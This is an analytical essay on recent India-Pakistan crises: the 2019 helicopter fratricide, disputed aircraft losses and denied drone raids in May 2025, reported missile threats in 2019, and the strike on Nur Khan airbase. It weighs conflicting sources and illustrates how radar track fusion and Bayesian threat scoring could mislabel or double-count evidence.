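- Air traffic control had called it back to base during the air battle, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. A defence official said it should have gone to a safer area instead. Nobody made sure that the missile crew knew it was coming.
- The Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), the air force network that combines radar data, had not marked the helicopter "red", or hostile.
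- The crew needed permission from the base air defence officer, whose job was to make sure the target was hostile, and got it.

The lack of a transponder reply was weaker evidence that the aircraft was hostile than it must have seemed. If hostile aircraft never replied and only 2 in 100 friendly aircraft flew with IFF off, a missing reply would multiply the odds that a track was hostile by 50. If 90 in 100 friendly aircraft flew with it off, a missing reply would multiply those odds by only 1.1. The missile crew seem to have relied on the written order while the helicopter crew followed the local habit.

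The air force's inquiry took nearly six months and blamed "system failure" and two officers. In May, Shukla reported that the air force had orders to hold back the findings, though the service said the inquiry was still in progress. The new air chief admitted the error in October, and in November India's Ministry of Defence told parliament in *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019) that the crash was "mistaken fratricide". The court martial convicted the chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, on five of nine charges and ordered his dismissal. The dismissal still needed the air chief's confirmation, and a High Court case was continuing. The court martial also reprimanded the senior air traffic control officer. Mohan reports in *AFT upholds court of inquiry into Srinagar chopper fratricide case of 2019* that both men had earlier challenged the inquiry before a military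 tribunal and lost. These findings deserve more trust than an anonymous briefing, because the accused had lawyers and a chance to contest them.

### The losses of 7 May 2025

Pakistan says it shot down six Indian aircraft on 7 May 2025, five over Indian-administered Kashmir and one over Indian Punjab. Wreckage supports about half that number. Clary's Stimson Center paper cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found three crash sites in India and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. There are no reports of piloted aircraft crossing into the other country's airspace, so any jet that crashed in India was presumably Indian. A video of an alleged fourth site appeared later, so Clary puts the losses at up to four. Investigators also had to separate real wreckage from AI-made images of downed jets.

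A January 2026 study by Adrien Fontanellaz for CHPM, a Swiss centre for military history, reached a similar result. The study found that images confirmed the loss of a Rafale with the serial number BS001, a Mirage 2000, and either a MiG-29 or a Su-30, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*. Missile Matters' *Operation Sindoor* explains that the third aircraft's type is uncertain because both the MiG-29 and the Su-30 use the ejection seat seen in the pictures.

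CHPM's independence is open to question. Four months after its study, *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026), a joint paper with an Indian air-power think tank, celebrated the Indian Air Force's performance. *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes* (Bilal, 2026), from Pakistan, likens the study to an amplification of "the aggressor's narrative". If the study favours India, its count of at least three Indian losses is more credible, but it may be too reluctant to accept further Indian losses.

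Honest error could explain some of the gap between three and six losses. CHPM took intact BrahMos missiles on the ground as a sign that at least one Indian pilot had dropped his weapons to dodge an attack. A jet that dives out of sight just as a missile should arrive looks much like a kill to a distant radar operator. One version of Pakistan's list has three Rafales, a Su-30, a MiG-29 and a large drone. It omits the Mirage 2000, whose wreckage is among the best evidence of an Indian loss, so whoever compiled that version either missed a kill or got its type wrong.

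The weapon is also uncertain. Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 air-to-air missile is usually credited, but a retired Indian general thinks a ground-launched missile is more likely, and Clary does not rule out Indian friendly fire. The Wire reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, had found that the PL-15 played "a decisive role", but in the passage The Wire quoted, the institute wrote only that the missile "may have contributed".

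General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, admitted on 31 May 2025 that India had lost aircraft. He called the figure of six "absolutely incorrect" but gave no other, adding that "Numbers are not important", as ThePrint quotes him. People have since tried to work out the number from paperwork:

- IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) reports that an Indian maintenance tender covers all 36 Rafales, which officials cite as proof that none was lost. The tender projects about 2,250 flying hours over five months. That is 12.5 hours a month for each of 36 jets or 14 for each of 32, so the workload fits either fleet. A tender is also weak evidence against a photograph of wreckage with a serial number.
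- The aviation publisher FlightGlobal lists 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35 a year earlier, according to Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha explains in *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告* (2026) that the underlying database relies mainly on sightings, flight tracking and public records. An aircraft could therefore drop off the list because nobody had seen it fly.
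- Aaj News' *Serial numbers of Indian Rafale jets downed by Pakistan revealed* (2025) repeats a British magazine's list of four lost Rafales, and complains that India has not shown clear photographs of them. A missing photograph does not prove a crash.

The FlightGlobal directory also cuts Pakistan's Erieye radar aircraft from nine to seven. Anyone who treats the Rafale figure as proof of Indian losses would also have to treat this cut as support for an Indian claim. In August 2025 India's air chief, Amar Preet Singh, said his forces had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters and one large surveillance aircraft, the last at a distance of 300 kilometres. Janes, a defence publisher, noted that he showed images of damage on the ground but none of the aircraft. India later raised its claim to about a dozen aircraft, according to Sen (2025), in *India Says It Downed US, China-Made Jets in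 Pakistan Conflict*, and Pakistan denied it. Like the F-16 claim of 2019, these claims are not supported by wreckage.

### Drone raids that Pakistan denied

India and Pakistan disagreed about whether any attack happened on the night of 7–8 May. Videos of Indian air defences firing show that the crews believed they were under attack, but nervous crews can fire at false tracks. Clary found no photographs of drone debris in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May, although India named one of the drones, the Turkish-made Songar. Indian newspapers later described most of the drones as cheap and basic, perhaps meant to clutter radars and make air defences reveal themselves.

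Pakistan probably did send the drones. India reported several hundred attacks by 9 May, its defences fired on two successive nights, and Pakistan acknowledged a drone attack on the third. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) also treats the raids on the first two nights as real. Drone debris photographed that first morning, or time-stamped radar tracks crossing the border, would greatly strengthen the case.

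Because Pakistan had denied the raids, India's reply on 8 May looked unprovoked, and Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". That day, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before, although its forces apparently had. The prime minister and the commanders who had ordered the raids now faced people who thought India had attacked twice without a Pakistani response. The denial may have been meant to limit escalation, but it also created pressure for a more visible response.

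### How Indian and Pakistani systems combine radar tracks

Track fusion turns reports from many sensors into one picture of the sky. India has not published its algorithms, but such systems generally follow these steps:

1. Each radar reports an echo's position and time.
2. The software converts the reports to one map and one clock.
3. It predicts where each known aircraft should be by now and matches new echoes to those predictions.
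4. It averages the matching reports, giving more weight to the more precise radars.
5. It labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown, using IFF replies, flight plans, speed and course.
6. It ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them.

Averaging improves the position. If two radars have independent typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the combined error is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so errors of 300 and 400 metres shrink to 240. The label does not improve in the same way. Ten radars can agree on exactly where a silent helicopter is without any of them revealing whose it is.

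CAPSS (2025), the think tank that co-published the anniversary paper, writes that the IACCS sends one air picture to every weapon system. Akashteer, a newer army system linked to army and air force radars, automatically detects and classifies threats and assigns a weapon to each. Most published results come from the Indian side. Layton (2025), writing for the Australian air force, repeats an Indian estimate that the country's defences engaged about 600 drones. In The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025), an army major tells a reporter that "Every threat was intercepted". A publication from PIB, the Indian government's press bureau, describes an "impenetrable wall". Indian officials have acknowledged some damage at four installations, so the major's claim cannot be literally true. None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms or wrong labels.

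Even less is known about Pakistan's system. CHPM describes a network of ground radars, listening stations and Erieye aircraft. In *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), Muhammad Waqas Haider, a former Pakistan Air Force officer, writes that a common data link also brought in information from space and let fighters shoot from unexpectedly long range. Ladwig considers it speculation that Erieyes guided missiles for fighters that kept their radars off.

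### Which errors fusion could prevent

The IACCS was already running in 2019 and had not marked the Mi-17 as hostile, but the battery could fire anyway. A software lock that prevented firing at aircraft not marked as hostile, or a link that showed the tower's information on the missile crew's screen, would probably have saved the helicopter.

A different rule would have repeated the mistake. If the software labeled a track hostile when it sent no IFF reply, flew outside the safe corridor and headed for a base, it would have labeled the Mi-17 hostile, since the helicopter met all three conditions. Fusion would then have sent the wrong label to every battery in range within seconds, and crews who trusted the software would have had less reason to call the tower.

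Shared track numbers could reduce double counting by showing that two crews had fired at the same aircraft. A second radar at another angle could also follow a jet that had turned across the first radar's beam. But the program would need to record "track lost" separately from "aircraft destroyed". If it merged the two, it would count every escape as a kill and give commanders a precise but wrong total during the battle.

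Sensor fusion could help least with the drone raids that Pakistan denied. It could trace the drones back towards their launch areas, but Pakistan's commanders already knew whether they had launched any, and the false information came from their spokesmen. India could publish the tracks to persuade outsiders, but that might reveal what its radars can and cannot detect.

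## The reported missile threats of February 2019

On the evening of 27 February 2019, a few hours after the air battle over Kashmir, Pakistan's foreign secretary told three Western ambassadors that India might fire nine missiles at her country that day. India fired none, and officials in Islamabad, New Delhi and Washington have since disagreed about how many missiles there were, what they were aimed at and who threatened whom. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that each side believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Outsiders have very little to examine, because a missile launcher that drives out of its garrison and back leaves no crater or wreckage, unlike a bomb or a shot-down jet.

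### The evening of 27 February

The most precise timeline comes from *Pulwama*, a chapter in a book by Ajay Bisaria, who was India's high commissioner (its ambassador) to Pakistan at the time. He writes that the American, British and French ambassadors were conferring in Islamabad at 4 p.m. when Pakistan's foreign ministry asked them to come in at five. At 5.45 the foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, paused the meeting to read out a message she had just received from the army. In it, the army said that India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan, to be launched at any time that day, and that the Indian navy had taken a threatening posture. Janjua asked the envoys to tell their capitals and to urge restraint on India. One envoy suggested that Pakistan tell India directly. Later that evening a senior official, Mohammad Faisal, summoned India's acting high commissioner and repeated the claim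 about nine missiles.

Bisaria was in Delhi that day and learned about the ambassadors' meeting from a diplomat who later reconstructed it for him. His deputy attended the meeting with Faisal. If the diplomats reported home as usual, the archives of five governments should contain a record of the warning.

*How Pakistan, India pulled back from brink of war* (2019), a Reuters report carried in Dawn, gives another version based on five sources. It describes a call that evening between India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, and Asim Munir, then head of Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence and now Chief of the Defense Forces. Doval said that Pakistan's capture of a pilot would not make India back off, and that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad each told Reuters that India had threatened to hit Pakistan with six missiles, but neither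 said who had delivered the threat. The minister said Pakistan had replied that it would fire three missiles for every Indian one.

Reuters' sources describe a threat that India made, whereas Janjua's message concerned preparations that Pakistan's army said it had discovered. The army had its information by 5.45 p.m., possibly before Doval called. Officials may later have merged the two, adding a specific number of missiles to Doval's general warning.

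### Three, six, nine or twelve missiles

Pakistani newspapers and politicians have given other accounts. The News' *US pulled back India after Pak threat to hit back*, published on 5 March 2019, reported that Modi and his service chiefs had selected at least nine targets, starting with two cities, probably Karachi and Bahawalpur. It reported that Pakistan had then picked 12 Indian cities to hit with conventional weapons. In the same article, a Pakistani cabinet minister said that India had planned to hit military targets in at least three places. The article cites sources in Washington and London, but it appeared one day after Pakistan's military gave a background briefing on the missiles. Bisaria says the briefing included "some embellishments".

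Unnamed sources gave another account in The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025). They said Pakistani intelligence expected India to fire BrahMos cruise missiles at air bases at 9 p.m. By their account, the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, ordered the head of the SPD to prepare conventionally armed missiles and assigned five targets, including Pathankot and Bhuj. He also told the American general in charge of Central Command that Pakistan would fire two missiles for each Indian one. Asad Umar, then a Pakistani minister, said in ARY News' *Pakistan warned India of launching nine missiles over any misadventure* that India had placed three missiles in Rajasthan and that Pakistan had promised nine in return.

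An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any missile threat to Pakistan. *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation* (2019), the government's account of the crisis from the Embassy of India, Cairo, dated 9 March, does not mention one either. Modi spoke more openly at an election rally in Patan on 21 April, where he said there would have been a "night of murder" if Pakistan had not freed the pilot. *Night of Murder*, a visual history of the crisis by Pellegrino and Lewis, includes a clip from the rally.

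Kurita (2022), in *The 2019 Pulwama Crisis and India-Pakistan Deterrence Stability in the New Era*, a study from a Japanese defence institute, cites a newspaper report of a speech in which Modi attributed the figure of 12 missiles to an unnamed American. As reported, Modi vouched only for the night of murder himself. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, an essay accompanying the visual history, writes that Modi repeatedly emphasised that the threat was real.

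Pompeo's memoir, as quoted in AFP's *Pompeo says US averted nuclear war between India, Pakistan* (2023), adds a claim about nuclear weapons. The table lists the main accounts in order of publication, except for Umar's, which is undated.

| Account | Indian preparations | Pakistan's planned reply | Who told whom | What the teller could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran Khan to parliament, 28 February 2019, in Dawn | Possible missile attack, no number | Unspecified retaliation | Not stated | Appearing strong while freeing the pilot |
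| The News, 5 March 2019 | At least nine targets | 12 cities, three missiles for one | Pakistan told the US and Britain; the US told India | Credit for deterring India |
| Reuters, in Dawn, 18 March 2019 | At least six missiles | Three for one | The intelligence agencies were in contact; nobody named the sender | Anonymous sources with differing interests |
| Modi, 21 April 2019, in Kurita | 12 missiles, according to an American | Not stated | Not stated | Votes |
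| Umar, in ARY News, undated | Three missiles | Nine missiles | Pakistan told Doval and India's intelligence chief | Defending his government against an opposition critic |
| Pompeo, January 2023, in AFP | "Its own escalation" | Possible nuclear strike, as India feared | An Indian official told Pompeo, who called Bajwa | Credit for preventing a war, before a possible presidential campaign |
| Bisaria, 2024 | Nine missiles, according to Pakistan | Not stated | Pakistan told three ambassadors, then India | Proof that Indian pressure worked |
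| The News, March 2025 | BrahMos strike on air bases | Two for one, five targets | Bajwa told an American general | Credit for Bajwa and the army |
| Yusuf and Zeb, February 2026 | Six targets, according to Indian media | Unspecified, but "debilitating" | Several competing versions | Yusuf joined Khan's government in 2019 |

The accounts variously use the number nine for Indian missiles, Indian targets and Pakistani missiles in reply. A threefold response to three Indian missiles would also be nine missiles, so someone may have confused India's threat with Pakistan's threatened response. This is only a guess, but it shows how little can be concluded from the exact figures. The accounts also disagree on whether Pakistan would have hit cities or military targets, which would have mattered far more to India than whether there were six missiles or nine.

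### Pompeo's claim about nuclear weapons

Pompeo was in Hanoi with President Trump for a summit with North Korea when an urgent call from India woke him. In the passage quoted in BBC's *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war*, he writes that his Indian "counterpart" believed Pakistan had begun to prepare nuclear weapons for a strike. Pompeo asked the Indian official to do nothing for the moment and contacted Bajwa, who denied the claim and believed India was preparing its own nuclear weapons. American diplomats then spent a few hours persuading each side that the other was not preparing its nuclear weapons.

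Pompeo does not name his Indian counterpart and calls the person "he". Dawn's *US ‘prevented’ South Asia nuclear war in 2019, claims Pompeo* treats this as a mistake, because India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. The State Department said in March 2019 that Pompeo had spoken to Doval as well as to the two foreign ministers, so he may have meant Doval. The department's list, as Reuters reported it, does not include Bajwa. The list may have been incomplete, but nothing the department said at the time supports the call with Bajwa, on which half the story depends. The Wire also quotes Pompeo admitting that he does not know precisely how close the two countries came to nuclear war.

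John Bolton, the American national security adviser, worked beside Pompeo in Hanoi and spoke to Doval that night. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis ‘in substance’* takes its title from his memoir. Bolton helped calm the tensions and would have gained by making the danger sound greater, so his dismissal of the danger is evidence against Pompeo's account.

Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat of India fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles ("mating" them). They do not name a source for this, though Yusuf talked to senior officers about the crisis in 2020. They also repeat Pompeo's claim that the Americans convinced both sides that neither was contemplating nuclear deployment. If Pakistan had no such fear, it did not need convincing. Bajwa may simply have answered one accusation with another, and Pompeo may have taken this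 for a sincere belief.

Both fears could still have been sincere. The SPD guards Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. If Bajwa did order it to prepare missiles with conventional warheads during the crisis, an Indian analyst who detected the activity could easily have mistaken it for nuclear preparation, especially if the missiles could carry either kind of warhead. However, the order appears only in an anonymous account published six years later.

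The Pakistanis had a similar reason to worry. Kurita reports that the Indian navy's carrier group, including nuclear-powered submarines, moved from an exercise to full operational readiness during the crisis. India had only two such submarines, and one, the *Arihant*, was built to carry nuclear missiles. It is unclear whether it had any on board. The navy announced the move on 17 March, well after the danger had passed, but Pakistan's army had already complained on 27 February about the Indian navy's posture.

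### What the NCA meeting was meant to convey

The NCA met on the day of the air battle. The News presented the meeting as a response to intelligence about the Indian missiles, but Pakistan cannot have called it for that reason. The army's spokesman had announced the meeting on 26 February, after the Balakot strike and before Pakistan captured the pilot. The members may still have discussed the missiles at the meeting.

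The announcement, with its pointed remark about what the NCA meant, was a stronger signal than the meeting itself. Kurita notes that the NCA issued no statement after the meeting, a first in its 19 years, and infers that Pakistan wanted to avoid a clear and provocative message in such a serious situation. According to Yusuf and Zeb, officials did say that Khan had expressed resolve to ward off aggression. They see such meetings as broad gestures of resolve, and add that several media reports took this one as an appeal to the major powers to restrain India.

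India publicly protested to Pakistan that the meeting was a provocation, but on the evening of 26 February Bisaria privately told Indian party leaders that the nuclear sabre-rattling was "only a distraction". He thought Pakistan was trying, as before, to make its nuclear threshold look lower than it was. Kidwai, the former SPD head, said in 2020 that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had served in the crisis to stop India from going beyond its initial strike. Kurita quotes him to support the view that Pakistan's threshold remained high.

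The meeting was therefore probably meant to remind Washington as much as Delhi that a larger war could become nuclear. Pakistan could send that reminder without moving any warheads. But if Pompeo's caller meant what he said, by the following night at least one senior Indian official no longer thought Pakistan was posturing.

### A bluff, a conventional strike or a nuclear one

An Indian launcher leaving its garrison could have meant a bluff, a conventional strike or a nuclear strike. If India was bluffing, it needed Pakistan to learn about the missiles but did not need to order a launch. For a conventional strike, the crews would have needed conventional warheads, target coordinates and a launch time, and Indian bases would have had to prepare for Pakistan's response. For a nuclear strike, warheads would have had to leave storage, unless they were already on a submarine, and the Political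 Council of India's NCA would have had to authorise their use.

Unit logs, cabinet minutes and American satellite or intercept records from that night could distinguish between these possibilities, but none are public. The ambassadors' cables could establish how many missiles Pakistan reported and when, but not whether the report was accurate, because the ambassadors knew only what Janjua had read to them.

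The outcome also doesn't show whether India meant its threat. India told the United States and Britain that it would escalate if Pakistan harmed the pilot. In one version reported by Yusuf and Zeb, the American national security adviser warned Pakistan that India would fire unless the pilot was released by a set time. Pakistan freed him, so the outcome would have been the same whether India was sincere or bluffing.

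The evidence is strongest for a conventional threat. Khan told parliament on 28 February that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before. He had some reason not to mention it, because he announced the pilot's release in the same speech and the threat made the release look like a concession. According to Kurita, an Indian newspaper reported the same day that Pakistan had warned the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so the story was not invented weeks later. Another Indian newspaper reported blackouts near military sites in Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad, which would suggest that Pakistan took the danger seriously.

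The Western diplomat in Islamabad who confirmed the threat to Reuters may have learned of it from Pakistan's own warning, so evidence from outside Pakistan matters more. A diplomat in New Delhi and officials in Washington told Reuters that the United States had asked India for an assurance that it would pull back from the threat to fire rockets. Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles were anything but conventional. The case that there were nuclear preparations depends on two beliefs that Pompeo reported four years later, and he says both were mistaken.

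Whether India would have fired is still unknown. Kurita cannot rule out that one or both governments spread the missile reports to draw in outside powers. Pakistan did tell the ambassadors before it told India, but perhaps only because it thought the Americans had more influence in Delhi.

Repetition has also made the evidence look stronger than it is. In his chapter, Bisaria attributes the number of missiles to the army's message and to Faisal, and never says himself that India had prepared nine. Yusuf and Zeb, citing an interview, write that Bisaria "claimed that Pakistan had credible information" about nine missiles. Unless he went further in the interview than in his book, their wording makes a Pakistani allegation look like Indian confirmation.

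### What a program would have had to work with

Suppose that an intelligence service had asked a program to score the signs that evening. A simple design begins with a base rate for each explanation, meaning how common it was in past crises. It then multiplies that rate by the probability of seeing each sign if the explanation were true:

P(explanation | signs) ∝ P(explanation) × P(sign 1 | explanation) × P(sign 2 | explanation) × …

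Finally, it rescales the results to add up to 100%. The formula assumes that the signs are independent of one another once the explanation is given.

The base rates would have been little better than guesses. Yusuf and Zeb count six military crises since 1998 and study five of them, including the later 2025 crisis. There was no public sign of Pakistani nuclear preparations in any of those five. Even if the true rate were 45% per crisis, five in a row without such preparations would occur about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). India's threat was also new because, as Kurita points out, nobody in earlier crises had threatened deep conventional missile strikes separately from a ground invasion.

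The signs would not have helped much either. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a Pakistani program initially assigns a 60% probability to an Indian bluff, 38% to a conventional strike and 2% to a nuclear strike.

| Chance of seeing the sign if India plans | A bluff | A conventional strike | A nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers leave their garrison | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| The navy goes to full readiness | 50% | 70% | 80% |
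| An official privately threatens to escalate | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Result after all three signs | 52% | 46% | 2.3% |

After three alarming reports, the estimate for a nuclear strike has barely changed, because each sign is also fairly likely if India is bluffing or preparing a conventional strike. A convoy leaving a warhead store would be more informative. If the chance of seeing one were 1% in a bluff, 2% before a conventional strike and 80% before a nuclear one, the estimate for a nuclear strike would rise to 56%. But India might also move warheads to protect them from Pakistani retaliation, or send out a decoy convoy to be seen by satellites. Raising the first two chances to 10% and 20% lowers the estimate to 11%. The difference between 56% and 11% comes entirely from assumptions about how India behaves, and Pakistan has almost no past cases to check them against.

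Counting the same report more than once could distort the score further. The army's message reached three embassies, and each passed it on. If the program puts the chance of an attack at 10% and one such report triples the odds, counting the message once raises the chance to 25%. If the program treats the original and the three embassy versions as four independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 81, raising the chance to 90%. To avoid this, it would have to record where each report came from, but governments often conceal that to protect their sources.

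Some signs exist because one side wants the other to see them. In May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days, and Yusuf and Zeb describe such tests as noise, meant to put India and outside powers on notice. In 2019 India hid its plans for the Balakot strike better than its missile threat, which it did not carry out. The Indian army chief told Bisaria before Balakot that a strike was coming, and Bisaria kept this from his colleagues in the foreign ministry. News of the missile threat reached several capitals within hours. A program that gave more weight to more visible preparations would have rated the missile attack as more likely than the Balakot strike.

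False reports can also cause real military activity. During the Mumbai crisis of 2008, a jailed al-Qaeda member telephoned Pakistan's president, posed as India's foreign minister and threatened an attack. Pakistan's military took extra precautions before the American secretary of state established that the call was a hoax. An Indian program would have detected Pakistani forces preparing for war but could not have identified a prisoner's phone call as the cause.

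Developers would also have to label the outcome of each past case. In mid-April 2019 Pakistan again warned Western diplomats of an imminent Indian attack, and again none came. Bisaria reports that the diplomats thought Pakistan was really nervous, and he suspects that it also saw raising false alarms as a form of insurance. If the developers labeled February as an attack that Pakistan had deterred, the program would learn to give such warnings more weight, whereas labeling it as a false alarm, like April, would have the opposite effect. The public record does not show which label is correct.

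## The strike on Nur Khan airbase and how it was read

Early on 10 May 2025 India hit Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, just over a mile from the headquarters of the SPD, which runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Unlike the missile threats of 2019, the strike left wreckage and witnesses, and satellite pictures showed the damage. Pakistan's military spokesman confirmed Indian attacks on three airbases within about an hour. It is less certain what the damaged buildings were for and what Pakistan's leaders thought India was trying to do.

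### What the missiles hit

The most exact time for the strike comes from Ahmad Subhan, a retired government employee living near the base, who said the first explosion rattled his windows at 2:09 a.m. Pakistani time (2:39 a.m. in India). His account appears in *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction published in BusinessWorld and based on more than a dozen interviews. He and two Pakistani security officials described at least two missile strikes as well as drone attacks. One of the officials, who visited the base the next day, said the attack had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft that was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer told reporters on 11 May that India had hit an operations command centre.

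Both descriptions may refer to the same buildings, since a visitor sees the roofs and a targeting officer thinks about the work done under them. The Pakistani official also had reason to make the damage sound minor, and the Indian officer had reason to make it sound important.

Satellite images show details that neither of them mentioned. In NDTV's *Pak Rebuilds Nur Khan Base Section Destroyed By India During Op Sindoor* (2025), a picture from before the attack shows two tractor-trailer trucks with awnings on either side. In a picture from 10 May, both trucks are wrecked and the neighbouring buildings are badly damaged. Pakistan had cleared the site by 17 May and was putting up new walls in early September. In *New satellite imagery*, Africk examined a picture taken several hours after the strike and found no clear damage to aircraft, which fits the official's statement that the tanker was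 in the air. The images also refute Pakistan's early claim, recalled by ThePrint, that its defences had intercepted the missiles and that all its assets were safe.

| Claimed target | Who makes the claim | Evidence so far | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roofs and a tanker's hangar | Unnamed Pakistani official who visited the base | Images show damaged buildings | Photographs from the ground, repair contracts |
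| Two specialised military trucks | NDTV, from satellite images | Trucks present before the strike and wrecked after it | Wreckage that reveals what they carried |
| An operations command centre | Senior Indian officer | The trucks could have been a mobile command post | Records of the base's radio traffic before and after |
| A buried command centre | Indian air-power think tank | Building work visible from above in earlier years | Plans of the site, evidence of damage underground |

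The claim about a bunker has the weakest support. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025) describes a deeply buried command centre that Pakistan used to show to visiting generals and enlarged in 2005 and 2015. Images of construction can show that a site was enlarged, but not that a missile later reached a room beneath it. A second Centre for Air Power Studies essay (2025) claims that hits on command facilities at Nur Khan and at Murid, another airbase, made any Pakistani air operation "untenable". But Jeffrey Lewis, whom Clary quotes in the Stimson Center paper, judged that the bases had suffered "some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". The evidence is better for Murid, where ThePrint cites images of a command building with a partly collapsed roof.

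The strike would be more dangerous if the bunker claim were true. The think tank also writes that the SPD's works department built at least 21 more such facilities. An Indian planner who believed this would have thought that the organisation in charge of the nuclear weapons also built bunkers for the air force, and that Pakistan might not regard an attack on one as purely conventional.

The type of missile remains unconfirmed, and marked fragments from the base would settle it. Clary lists BrahMos and SCALP cruise missiles and several Israeli-made weapons among those India reportedly used that night. A Pakistani official and an Indian source told Reuters that BrahMos missiles were used in some of the strikes, but neither linked them to this base. Another Pakistani official later made that link, claiming that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear. The type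 matters because, according to BusinessWorld, Pakistan believes the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, while India says it carries only a conventional one.

### The base and its neighbours

Nur Khan is a military transport hub and houses the tankers that refuel Pakistani fighters in flight. It is part of the Chaklala cantonment, a large military district near the capital, and ThePrint places it next to the army's general headquarters. The SPD has its offices in the same cantonment. Reuters puts them just over a mile from the base, and Clary puts them "over a kilometer away". These figures are compatible, particularly since an airbase is a few kilometres long and neither source says where it measured from.

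The base lies close to the headquarters of the NCA's staff. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a study for the British think tank BASIC, writes that it lies close to the NCA itself, but the NCA is a committee. A hit on the headquarters could have killed the officers who control the movement of nuclear weapons and cut their communications. It would not necessarily have harmed the prime minister or the ministers who sit on the NCA.

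A precision weapon is unlikely to miss by a mile, so India could be confident of not hitting the SPD by accident. But a BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre a second and would cover the mile between the trucks and the SPD in about two seconds, so until the explosion a Pakistani radar operator would have had almost no basis for telling which of the two it was aimed at.

Software that compares impact points with a list of sensitive sites would have had a similar problem. If it flagged every strike within two kilometres of a nuclear headquarters, it would probably have flagged this one, but with a radius of one kilometre it would not. Whether commanders saw a nuclear alert would have depended on the radius the programmer chose, and they could not have inferred India's intentions from either result.

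### How a conventional strike can threaten nuclear forces

When conventional and nuclear forces share sites, systems or links, an attack on one can endanger the other. Specialists call this entanglement. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, described the problem in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He considered a war in Europe in which NATO might destroy Soviet radars, airfields and submarines simply to win the conventional fight. Soviet commanders would have seen their nuclear forces weaken and might have concluded that NATO was preparing to disarm them.

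James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, applied the argument to command systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many radars, satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. One danger he describes is that a state attacks such a system to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and its opponent thinks the attack is preparation for a nuclear one. He calls this "misinterpreted warning".

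Applied to Nur Khan, the argument would run like this:

1. India hits the base for conventional reasons.
2. Officers at the SPD hear the explosions and do not know whether their own building is next.
3. They take precautions, such as moving commanders, dispersing weapons or giving local officers more authority.
4. India or the United States detects the precautions and takes them for preparations to fire.
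5. India strikes again to prevent a launch, which confirms the SPD's fears.

The first step happened, though India may also have had other reasons. The second is very plausible, since the blasts woke people in Islamabad. No public evidence shows that Pakistan took the third step in response to the strike, and the last two could not happen without it.

Pakistan's recessed posture affects the third step in two ways. Weapons that need assembling are harder to launch in a panic. But the system relies on a central staff to order their assembly and movement, and that staff would have a strong reason to act early if it expected to lose its headquarters.

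The public evidence from Nur Khan is more about nuclear and conventional forces sharing sites than about them sharing equipment, which was Acton's worry. McClafferty writes that India struck places with nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles at or near them. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) reports an Indian claim that some of the bases housed nuclear assets, but adds that American observers and Pakistani sources have rejected it. Rakesh Sood is a former Indian diplomat, so he had no obvious reason to include the rebuttal unless he took it seriously.

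India and Pakistan have had an agreement since 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Some of McClafferty's interviewees credit it with keeping such sites safe during the crisis. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material. It does not clearly cover a military headquarters, and it does not mention airbases next to one.

### A blow to air operations

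The rest of the night's targets support a conventional explanation. According to Clary, India hit Nur Khan in the same wave as the Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur bases, then attacked Sargodha, Bholari and Jacobabad. It also struck command or drone facilities at Murid and radar sites in three other places. India appears to have been trying to weaken Pakistan's air force, and Nur Khan, with its tankers and possible command post, fits that aim.

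The damage at Nur Khan was modest. At Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, India cratered the runways to ground aircraft temporarily, but at Nur Khan the reported damage was to roofs, a hangar and trucks. If India's only aim was to disrupt flying, it chose a small target in a place where an attack was certain to attract attention. By 5 a.m. Pakistani time, Pakistan had announced its own operation against Indian bases.

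India's explanation allows for a second purpose. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, the director-general of air operations, said on 11 May that after repeated Pakistani drone attacks it "was time to convey some message" by striking "where it would hurt". When he reached Nur Khan in his list of targets, he paused and added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad."

### A hint at decapitation

A decapitation strike aims to kill the leaders who can order nuclear use, or to destroy their headquarters. India did not attempt one. It hit trucks and buildings a mile from the SPD's headquarters, sent no second wave against the headquarters itself and, as McClafferty notes, did not mobilise its army for an invasion. It may still have wanted Pakistan to consider what the next missile could hit.

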